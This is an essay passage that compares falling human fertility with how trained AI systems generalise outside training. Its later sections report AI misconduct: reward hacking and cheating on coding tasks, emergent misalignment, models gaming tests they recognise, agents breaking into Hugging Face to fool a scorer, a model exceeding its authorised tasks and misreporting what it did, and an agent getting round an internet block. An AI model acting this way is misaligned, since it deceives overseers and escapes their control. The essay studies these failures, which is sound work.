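Kaj Sotala doesn't think modern reproduction is a break from the past, because people have always weighed children against other needs. His *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* says the balance depends on how much of a burden children are. Foragers have to carry small children and feed them well into their teens, so they prefer fewer children than farmers, who can put them to work early. Sotala thinks modern wealth has returned people to habits more like those of foragers, an idea he takes from the economist Robin Hanson.

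He relies on an anthropology textbook for evidence that foragers limited their families long before modern contraception, often by infanticide. The Ache of Paraguay killed about one-fifth of their children. The Tapirapé of Brazil allowed only three children per family. Among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, women often had brief affairs before settling into a lasting relationship, and many babies born in that period were buried at birth. Researchers recorded 54 infanticides among 141 Ayoreo births, or 38%.

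These figures show that sex did not lead automatically to children in the past, and that parents had some say. A newborn dies without care, so somebody always had to want to keep it. But the figures do not show that foragers had families as small as modern ones. In a 1993 survey of traditional societies, Gillian Bentley and colleagues found an average of about 5.6 births per woman among foragers and 6.6 among farmers who cultivated land intensively. Even the Ache, who killed so many children, averaged about eight births per woman when they lived in the forest.

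Sotala's case looks stronger if we count surviving children. The human population grew extremely slowly before farming, so on average only slightly more than two of a woman's children can have lived to become parents, which is close to the modern figure. But the number was low then mainly because many children died against their parents' wishes, while today it is low mainly because people choose to conceive fewer.

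Limiting a family could also have raised a forager's fitness. Nicholas Blurton Jones calculated in 1986 that women of the !Kung, foragers in southern Africa, would leave the most surviving children by giving birth about every four years, roughly as they did. A mother who gave birth more often would have had to carry two children at once on long trips to gather food, and more of her children would have died. Studies of other foragers have not clearly repeated this result. Even if it holds for all foragers, it counts against Sotala's comparison, because a third or fourth child in a rich country today is very unlikely to cause the death of a sibling. People may still weigh children against other needs in the old way, but doing so now lowers their fitness.

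Sotala also cites a 2022 study in which 78% of people had children or wanted them. He considers this more important than falling birth rates, which are recent and may not last. In 1989, the anthropologist Paul Turke took nearly the opposite view, arguing that humans have no strong inborn desire to conceive, apart from the desire for sex, and that they have smaller families when they lose contact with the relatives who would help raise the children.

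The survey suggests that Turke overstated his case, although people may say they want children because their culture expects it. Yet someone who wants two children and stops after having them could usually have left more descendants by having more, even though they are acting on an evolved desire.

### Did contraception cause the decline?

Much of the fertility decline in Western countries happened before effective modern contraception arrived. French fertility began to fall in the late eighteenth century, and most of western Europe followed from about the 1870s. White American women had about seven children each in 1800 and about three and a half in 1900. By the 1930s, fertility in England and Sweden had dropped below two children per woman. The contraceptive pill became available in 1960.

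Couples limited births mainly through withdrawal, abstinence, abortion and, from the middle of the nineteenth century, rubber condoms. Withdrawal requires no technology, and people have known about it since ancient times. The first change was therefore in how many children people wanted, or in how acceptable they found it to limit births. This weakens Eliezer Yudkowsky's account, in which contraception is part of a sudden burst of technology that separated human desires from fitness.

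Contraception still affects how many children people have, because nearly half of all pregnancies worldwide are unintended and many of these end in births. Better contraceptives prevent more such births, and they spread through poorer countries as world fertility fell steeply after the 1960s.

There is also some evidence that older sexual motives would still help people reproduce without contraception. In 1993, Daniel Pérusse reported that higher-status men in Quebec had more sexual opportunities but not more children. He estimated how many conceptions the men's sexual behaviour would have produced without contraception, and status predicted that number well. But this assumes that people would behave the same way without contraception, and many would probably be more careful.

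The warning argument does not depend on the pill, but the history suggests that the change was much more gradual than the "sharp left turn" implies. Someone following French birth records from 1780 could have noticed the change more than a century before the burst of technology Yudkowsky describes was complete.

### The argument from sperm banks

Critics of Cannell argue that men would compete to donate sperm if they wanted as many descendants as possible. Instead, sperm banks usually have to pay them, even though a donor can father hundreds of children. In 2023, a Dutch court ordered Jonathan Jacob Meijer to stop donating after finding that he had fathered at least 550.

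Most men could not do what Meijer did, because sperm banks turn away many applicants and customers pass over many accepted donors. Allan Pacey and colleagues (2023) examined nearly 12,000 applications to a sperm bank operating in Denmark and the United States. Fewer than 4% of the applicants provided sperm that the bank released for use. Donors also have to visit regularly and abstain from sex beforehand, which could get in the way of a relationship.

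These obstacles are too small to explain why so few men try. Suppose an applicant has a 4% chance of acceptance and an accepted donor fathers 25 children. The average applicant then gains 0.04 × 25 = 1 child in return for some paperwork and perhaps a few months of visits. For a man who would otherwise have two children, this raises his expected offspring by half. He could also find out cheaply whether his sperm was suitable. In Pacey's study, more than half of the applicants chose to drop out.

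Sperm donation is a test of whether men pursue relative fitness. Only a limited number of women want donor sperm, so donors mostly compete with one another for a fixed number of births. If every man applied, donors would father fewer children each, and the size of the population would barely change.

The test is clear because it separates having descendants from nearly everything that usually comes with it, such as sex, marriage and raising a child. Very few men seem to want descendants on those terms. This is strong evidence that fitness is not a goal for most people, even when they understand it. It is weaker evidence about how well evolved motives work in everyday life, because no ancestral man could have had children this way, so selection could not have favoured men who wanted to.

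### Is selection closing the gap?

If some people have more children for reasons their children inherit, their share of the population will grow and fertility should rise again. Jason Collins and Lionel Page (2019) added this effect to UN projections, which assumed that fertility in rich countries would settle near a fixed level. They found that fertility would rise instead, and that the world's population was unlikely to stabilise in the foreseeable future.

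An example with invented numbers shows why the effect can be strong. Take 100 women, of whom 20 have no children, 20 have one, 35 have two, 15 have three and 10 have four. They have 175 children between them, or 1.75 each. But large families contain more of the children, so the average child has a mother who had 2.6. Suppose that fathers follow the same pattern. In the breeder's equation, the selection difference *S* is then 2.6 − 1.75 = 0.85. If 20% of the variation in family size is heritable, the next generation should average

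1.75 + 0.2 × 0.85 = 1.92.

One more generation would bring fertility back to about 2.1. In simulations of England and Wales from 1750 to 2050, even a modest correlation between mothers' and daughters' family sizes substantially increased population growth.

Twin studies support a heritability of 20% or more, but estimates based directly on DNA are often nearer 10%, which would halve the speed. A larger problem is that a variant linked to having many children in one country or generation may have no such effect in another, and selection cannot build up a response if the favoured variants keep changing. Felix Tropf and colleagues (2017) studied about 35,000 people from seven populations and found that combining the groups could hide up to 75% of the heritability of family size found within them.

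In this example, culture also changes fertility faster than selection does. World fertility fell by 1.06 births per woman between 1990 and 2024, slightly more than one generation. That fall is about six times the 0.17 births per woman that selection would add in a generation. Since 2019, fertility has continued to fall in many of the countries where Collins and Page forecast a recovery. Their model could still be right over a longer period if culture stops pushing fertility down.

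Selection can act quickly when a society's customs are stable. On Île aux Coudres, an island in Quebec, the average age at which women had their first child fell from about 26 to about 22 over 140 years. Emmanuel Milot and colleagues (2011) used church records and family trees to separate genetic effects from others, and concluded that much of the change was genetic. But they studied only one small community, and genetic effects are hard to separate from cultural ones because relatives share customs as well as genes.

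A study of about 130,000 Icelanders provides more direct evidence. Augustine Kong and colleagues (2017) gave each person a genetic score that adds up the small effects of many variants associated with staying longer in education. Those with higher scores had fewer children and had them later, even among people with the same amount of schooling. Among those born between 1910 and 1990, the average score fell by about 0.01 standard deviations per decade.

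Kong's group considers this fast by evolutionary standards, and thinks the full genetic component could be falling two or three times as quickly as their score. But at the measured rate, the score would take 1,000 years to fall by one standard deviation. Meanwhile, Icelanders spent more and more years in education, so social changes easily outweighed the genetic change. The study shows that selection is acting on people today, but not necessarily by strengthening their desire for children. It may simply be favouring whatever leads people to start families early.

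Parents can also pass on the habit of having large families through upbringing. The Amish, a religious group in North America, often have six or seven children, most of whom stay in the community. Their population grew from about 5,000 in 1900 to about 400,000 in 2024, and it doubles roughly every 20 years. At that rate, it would reach 8 billion in less than 300 years. This won't happen, because land and other limits would intervene and more children might leave, but a small group with high fertility could still greatly change a long-range projection.

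Low fertility would take a long time to threaten the species. Replacement requires 2.1 births per woman, so at a constant 1.8, each generation would be about 86% as large as the one before. A population of 10 billion would take about 49 generations, or nearly 1,500 years, to fall to 5 million, the population when farming began. At 1.4 births, it would take about 560 years. Either period leaves ample time for groups with higher fertility to become the majority.

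Cannell can fairly cite this as a reason to doubt that low fertility will lead to extinction. But selection would close the gap without making the people who now prefer careers, travel or two well-educated children want larger families. Those people would leave fewer descendants, and people with other preferences would replace them.

### What the evidence favours, and what could change it

Cannell is right about the species so far, and the birth figures give no reason to expect extinction for many centuries. The studies in Albuquerque and Sweden support the opposing view about individuals, because people who could have left more descendants put their resources into other things. Sotala better explains why they do so, arguing that the motives are old and that foragers had to balance them too. But he is wrong to infer that human reproduction has not diverged from fitness, since the same motives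 now lead people to have fewer descendants than they could.

Longer family records would provide the best test of whether small families eventually leave more descendants. In the Nordic countries, researchers could link modern population registers to parish records that cover the nineteenth-century famines. If descendants of small, prosperous families survived those famines at a much higher rate, and were more numerous several generations later, low fertility might still increase fitness over the long run. If they were not more numerous, Boone and Kessler's proposal would be much less plausible.

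Sotala's account predicts that people will have more children when raising them is less of a burden. Governments have tried to reduce that burden with cash, childcare and parental leave, but these policies have usually had small effects on births. South Korea spent heavily on them, yet its fertility fell to 0.72 births per woman in 2023. The payments may have been too small compared with the cost of housing, education and lost careers. A country that removed most of these costs would provide a much stronger test. If fertility returned to three or four, that would suggest that people had been responding to the burden of raising children, as foragers did. If it stayed below two, we would have more reason to think that people prefer what modern life offers instead.

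Genetic studies could help settle whether selection is restoring the link between what people want and how many descendants they have. Researchers would need to ask young adults how many children they want, count the children they later have, and repeat this over several generations in the same population. If selection is strengthening the desire for children, genetic variants linked to that desire should become more common. Studies of education or age at first birth can't settle this. A generation is about 30 years, so a clear result is unlikely before the end of the century.

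## How trained AI systems behave outside their training conditions

Since 2021, researchers have published experiments in which they train an AI system toward a known goal, change its environment and observe what it does. Nobody can rerun human evolution this way. Where the AI experiments apply, we can check the warning argument against AI systems themselves instead of reasoning from humans.

### The coin at the end of the level

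CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents that earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. The coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The layout varied from level to level, so an agent could not succeed by memorising a route.

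The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agents still handled the obstacles well, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They seemed to have learned to move right, and further tests favoured this over the explanation that they were heading for the wall. A later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), reported that its trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent that showed how often an agent would hit the coin in passing. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at staying alive.

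Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation by two conditions. The agent earns little reward in the new environment, and its path through that environment, *τ*, satisfies on average

P(*τ*, if the agent is pursuing some goal) > P(*τ*, if it is not).

The second condition distinguishes an agent that runs skilfully to the wrong place from one that falls into a pit. It concerns only behaviour, so we can apply it without deciding whether the agent wants anything.

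More varied training reduced the failure. When 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agents were much more likely to pursue the coin in the test. Yet an agent that always ran right and hit the coin by accident in 55.5% of those levels would have missed it in only about 0.9% of all training levels (44.5% of 2%). Training can evidently respond to a very small difference in reward. That helps developers who vary the right thing, but a few wrongly rewarded answers might also teach a system something unwanted.

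*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a similar result from scattering the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level during training. The agents then went for coins anywhere in a level. In a maze game, however, agents that had always found cheese in the top right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was somewhere else. Agents trained with the cheese spread around that corner still used location as a guide unless the region was quite large.

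The agents' behavior in another of Langosco and colleagues' games resembles the human taste for sugar. Agents earned reward for opening chests, and each chest took one key. Keys were scarce in training, so it made sense to pick up every key. When the researchers made keys plentiful, the agents routinely collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

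Langosco and colleagues mention human evolution as an illustration, but their results do not depend on it. They confirm, for small networks playing simple games, that a correct reward may not determine which goal a system learns. They also show that developers can correct this if they know which two possible goals to separate, as the researchers did in CoinRun because they had built the ambiguity themselves.

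### A wrong signal or a wrong lesson

The CoinRun agents learned the wrong lesson from a correct reward. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a paper on failures in AI agents, distinguishes this kind of failure from specification gaming, also called reward hacking, in which the reward itself is wrong and the system scores well by doing something its developers did not intend.

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) studied a flawed training signal. They trained 11 small language models to satisfy simulated users, half of whom preferred to be told what they wanted to hear. One of these users, an aspiring fashion model, asked whether to take up smoking to stay thin. After training, a chatbot told this user to "go for it", but gave sensible advice to a cautious parent who asked about smoking to relieve stress.

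Larger models did less harm than smaller ones when they played a therapist (rank correlation between size and harm of −0.84), but more harm when they played a general assistant giving advice (+0.81). A model's scores on most standard safety tests did not predict how it would respond to this training. The models' earlier habits also gave them some protection, because training on a model's own answers cannot reward a harmful answer the model never gives.

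The smoking advice shows a system learning what its reward favoured, much as the hens selected for individual egg counts evolved the traits that selection favoured. The warning argument is about a system generalising wrongly from a correct signal.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formalizes Hubinger and colleagues' point that when training cannot distinguish two goals, it may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one. The proof shows that this can happen, but only experiments can measure how often.

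### Insecure code

Language models first learn from a vast amount of human writing, and this affects what they learn from later training. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's model GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples. The examples were 6,000 requests for help with Python programming, each followed by an answer containing a security flaw. The model then misbehaved on questions that had nothing to do with programming, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment.

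*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model that specialises in code. The effect did not appear when the examples contained secure code, or when they presented the insecure code as educational. The educational examples contained insecure code too, so the flaws alone cannot explain the effect. The models apparently responded to what the examples implied about the assistant that wrote them.

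In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers reproduced the result and extended it to bad advice on health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, maths and science. Every set of wrong answers caused a similar degree of misalignment, and more than the insecure code did. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, so a person checking the data might miss the more harmful examples.

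One explanation is that this kind of fine-tuning selects a harmful persona, a character that then governs the model's behaviour in many settings. If so, a model that learns to give bad car advice becomes more like a character who would give it. Yudkowsky describes human motives as many separate desires, each tied to a different way in which our ancestors reproduced successfully. Emergent misalignment suggests that a language model's dispositions are more closely connected, so a small change can shift many of them together.

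*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which covers eight open models and thirteen sets of training examples, found that susceptibility to the effect varied widely and had no clear relation to model size. Deception increased fairly consistently, but all the models also became less coherent and some became less capable, so part of the change was a loss of skill rather than the skilful pursuit of a bad goal. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could help predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards.

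According to *Conditional misalignment* (2026), common remedies for misalignment may leave the bad behaviour in place but make it appear only in certain contexts. GPT-4o models trained on a mixture containing insecure code misbehaved more when a question came with a template for writing code, even if the question was not about code. A developer who tested only questions without the template would underestimate how much the models misbehave.

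These studies are weaker evidence for the warning argument than they may seem. The training examples themselves showed bad conduct, so the studies don't show that rewarding good conduct can produce bad conduct. But they do show that developers can badly misjudge how far the effects of a training set will spread.

### When cheating spread beyond coding

Betley and colleagues chose harmful examples on purpose, but in November 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that something similar could start with ordinary reinforcement learning. They used coding environments from the company's production training in which a model could earn reward by cheating instead of solving the problem. Eshuijs and colleagues summarise the study as finding that learning to cheat led to wider misalignment on safety tests and in realistic agentic tasks, where a model takes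 a series of actions instead of just answering a question.

Anthropic's researchers then applied standard safety training based on human ratings. Afterwards, the model behaved well in chat evaluations but remained misaligned in agentic tasks. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) treats such results as a reason not to judge agents by their answers to questions.

The initial cheating was specification gaming, because training rewarded it. The failure of safety training to fix it is closer to CoinRun. Safety training rewarded good behaviour only in conversations, so a model could earn the reward by becoming trustworthy either in general or only in conversations. This case is also closer to the evolutionary argument than the insecure-code experiments are, although the model had learned to behave badly before safety training began.

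One successful remedy was more varied safety training, which is like moving some of the coins. Another was "inoculation prompting", in which the developer tells the model during training that a shortcut is acceptable in that setting, so that taking it no longer implies bad character. The educational examples in Betley and colleagues' control work on the same principle. Inoculation prompting changes what the model learns from cheating but does not prevent the cheating.

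Eshuijs and colleagues caution that the Anthropic study used closed models and published few training details, so others cannot easily check whether its results apply elsewhere. The remedy also has limits, since researchers found that having models read documents describing reward hacking as acceptable did not prevent broader misalignment once the models learned to hack.

### Good conduct that carried over

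Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, tested at OpenAI whether a little good training can affect a model's behavior broadly, as a little bad training can. They described 15 traits, such as honesty, fairness and openness to correction, and used a language model to generate realistic conversations that tested those traits. They replaced 5% of a model's normal reinforcement learning with these conversations and compared it with a model that received the same amount of normal training.

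The first model did better on 44 of 53 tests from outside the training set, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and 3 declines were statistically significant.

In a stricter experiment, the 5% contained only conversations about health. The resulting model still did better on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. Four of the results appear below, on scales where the best possible score is 1.

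| Test | Standard training | With 5% health conversations |
|---|---|---|
| General misalignment | 0.840 | 0.877 |
| Alignment questions | 0.940 | 0.983 |
| Not cheating on impossible coding tasks | 0.136 | 0.400 |
| Not deceiving in its written reasoning | 0.595 | 0.663 |

The first difference could be due to chance. The coding result is more impressive, because conversations about health don't cover how to treat an impossible programming task. It is direct evidence that good conduct can extend beyond the situations in which training rewarded it. But a model that scores 0.400 still cheats a great deal, and the tests covered only known kinds of failure. Scores on different alignment tests were also only weakly related across OpenAI's models, with an average rank correlation of about 0.11, so a model that does well on one test may do badly on another.

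The improved model also resisted later harmful fine-tuning better than the comparison model. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested this kind of resistance more severely. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, to follow a written constitution with rules against causing harm and cheating on evaluations. They used synthetic documents about the rules, example answers, and reinforcement learning with a second model as judge. They then rewarded the model for breaking the rules.

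In one experiment, training rewarded harmful answers to requests presented as maths problems. The original model's rate of seriously harmful answers to such requests rose from 8% to 82% in 60 training steps. Models with the constitution reached 60% after 60 steps and had almost caught up with the original model after 120. Rewarding obedience to the constitution on some other prompts slowed the change further but did not stop it.

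Before 92% of their harmful answers, the models argued that their rules did not apply, so they had not simply forgotten them. For example, they argued that a homemade knife was only "a small weapon". The original model made such arguments before 34% of its harmful answers. The earlier training also still had some effect. The models with the constitution cheated less on written tasks unlike the coding tasks used to teach cheating.

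This experiment supports Pope's point that behaviour depends on what a system's latest training rewards. Models with a good character worded their excuses better, but their character gave them little lasting protection from the effects of a bad reward.

### Repair by automated researchers

Developers can also look for failures and train them away. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to train away ten known problems, including deception, flattery, power seeking and reward hacking. For each, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 searched the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small model, with about 30 minutes of computing time per attempt. The agents could not use test questions or copy answers from a stronger model.

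Each method's score combined three to five tests. For each test, the researchers measured the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score, then calculated the share of that gap the method had closed. The method's overall score was the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two tests and 10% on a third would score 40%, although its ordinary average would be 57%. If it made no progress on the third test, it would score zero. This discouraged the agents from perfecting the model's behaviour on one test and neglecting the others.

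The leading method for each of the ten problems also improved results on a test that the agents had never seen. Selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and reduced nearly all the problems in simulated conversations designed to provoke them. But the improvement did not generalise when the agents worked toward only one test. As in CoinRun, varied training conditions helped the intended behaviour generalise.

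The agents also beat proposals from 28 experienced researchers, though those researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The main limitation is that somebody must already have characterised a failure well enough to build several tests for it. The experiment shows that repair can be quick and fairly general once people know what is wrong, but it does not address failures that nobody has noticed. The agents also sometimes cheated, for example by resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a better score by chance. Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts and excluded those attempts.

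### What the Hugging Face agents pursued

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a hacking evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined what the agents were trying to achieve. Each agent was supposed to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden string of characters as proof. Some agents had accidentally been given impossible tasks.

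The agents did not need to steal answers, because they had already worked out how to generate the strings. But they believed that an automated scorer would also check whether they had obtained the strings in the intended way. According to METR, the attack seemed mainly intended to find out how the scorer worked, so that the agents could fool it. METR understands that OpenAI had not actually implemented this check.

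The CoinRun agents had learned to pursue a substitute for what earned reward. The Hugging Face agents seemed to pursue a passing score itself, more like a person who consciously pursues genetic fitness than one who just likes sugar. This should not reassure developers, because a system that pursues the score has no reason to do the task when the two conflict.

However, some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, which an agent interested only in its own score would not do. The incident is good evidence that capable agents can pursue unauthorised aims with great skill, but poor evidence about which kind of failure produced those aims, because METR's investigation did not cover earlier incidents in training. Training may have rewarded similar cheating, which would be a wrong signal, or the agents may have extended other lessons to a new situation, which would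 be a wrong generalisation.

### Withholding a model that failed

After the attack, OpenAI trained its next model, GPT-6 Astra, to respect safety restrictions more reliably. Based partly on the attack, it also built a test of whether a model would go beyond its authorised target when given a very hard or impossible task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, without its normal safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

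Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in simulations by the UK government's AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks through the software supply chain. In September, OpenAI added a caution to *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Transformer, a publication about AI, noted that GPT-6 Astra was remarkably aware of being evaluated, so it might have behaved well to pass.

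Later that month OpenAI shelved its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026) that the model tended to exceed its authorised tasks without checking back, and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off, which Mint's account suggests was between persistence on difficult tasks and the risk of unauthorised actions. Breeders face a similar problem when selecting for one trait also brings out another.

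OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company had briefly paused training its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access.

Before releasing an AI system, developers can invent a test for a situation that has never occurred, and can change the training method as well as reject the result. Natural selection has no real counterpart to this. The nearest equivalent may be the miscarriage of embryos with serious chromosomal faults, which stops some failures early. But that process itself evolved, and can detect only the sorts of fault that past embryos had.

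How much protection testing gives depends on how often unsafe models pass. Suppose that one in ten candidate models is safe and always passes, and that 20% of the unsafe ones pass because they recognise the tests. Of every 100 candidates, 10 safe and 18 unsafe models pass, so a model that passes has a 36% chance of being safe. If only 2% of the unsafe models pass, the chance rises to 85%. Repeatedly discarding models until one passes also selects for whatever makes a model pass. This may be good conduct or skill at recognising tests, so developers can end up selecting a model that behaves well only when tested.

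### Can the warning be tested?

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that Yudkowsky and Soares have protected their theory from evidence. The three published the essay through Mechanize, a company whose critics, by their account, say its work endangers the world. They say that a theory about training methods already in use should make predictions about the systems those methods have produced, though they don't demand proof from an existing superintelligence. If the theory predicts only what future superintelligent systems will do, they argue, nobody can test it in time.

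Barnett and colleagues also dispute the examples that Yudkowsky and Soares offer as signs of "alien drives". These include a Claude model using blackmail in a test, xAI's chatbot Grok praising Hitler, and ChatGPT flattering its users. They point out that people blackmail, flatter and hold hateful opinions too. Emergent misalignment lends some support to this reading, since the persona explanation traces bad behaviour to characters in human writing. But a powerful system could do serious harm even with human-like motives.

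Yudkowsky and Soares consider the friendliness of current language models weak evidence about the models' motives, because developers trained them to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues respond by comparing this doubt to suspecting that a coworker who brings in homemade cookies is plotting to poison everyone. Such a plot is possible, but nobody would believe in it without specific evidence.

The comparison is only partly fair. We trust the colleague because we know a lot about other people, and because nobody rewarded that person millions of times for handing out cookies. Behaviour that training did not directly reward is better evidence than friendly conversation, which reveals little when both theories predict it. This better evidence is mixed. Training on health conversations reduced cheating in code, but safety training in chat left agents misaligned.

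The charge of untestability is therefore too broad. One part of the warning view is that a correct reward can instil the wrong goal. Hubinger and colleagues predicted this for ordinary systems in 2019, and CoinRun confirmed it. If the agents had reliably sought the moved coin, and other systems had also kept to their intended goals, that part of the view would have been in doubt. The charge is much stronger against the claim that goals will diverge so far that a powerful system kills everyone, because the experiments neither confirm that claim nor rule it out.

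Yudkowsky's argument that humanity has only one attempt is a reply to that claim. He argues that the decisive change of circumstances comes when an AI system is able to overpower humanity, and present systems have not reached that point. If he is right, we would expect good results so far even if the methods were going to fail.

Barnett and colleagues doubt that the line is so sharp. They point to Microsoft, which would be hard to switch off but could not take over the world. They argue that AI systems will pass through a similar intermediate range, and that people will see and correct problems on the way, as developers did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. The events of 2026 partly support this. The harm from the Hugging Face attack was survivable, and OpenAI changed its training and withheld a later model. But correction takes time. In September, an OpenAI agent in training got around a block on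 internet access. Monitoring raised an alarm after 15 minutes, according to Mint, and the run ended about two and a half hours later, a delay that may or may not be tolerable depending on what the agent can do in that time.

Barnett and colleagues consider human learning a better guide than evolution. They write that a person raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will predictably condemn it too, so people do get what they train for. But a learned value can last while new incentives change what people or models treat as permitted. Medieval European merchants who accepted the ban on usury developed contracts that earned them a similar return under another name. Khursheed and colleagues' models did something comparable when they generated arguments that their rules did not cover a request.

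The analogy with evolution is no longer needed to study how training shapes present AI systems. Experiments can test the training process directly, with controls, and can be repeated many times. They cannot yet show what happens when a system gains the power to escape correction altogether, and the warning view still relies on the human case for that question.
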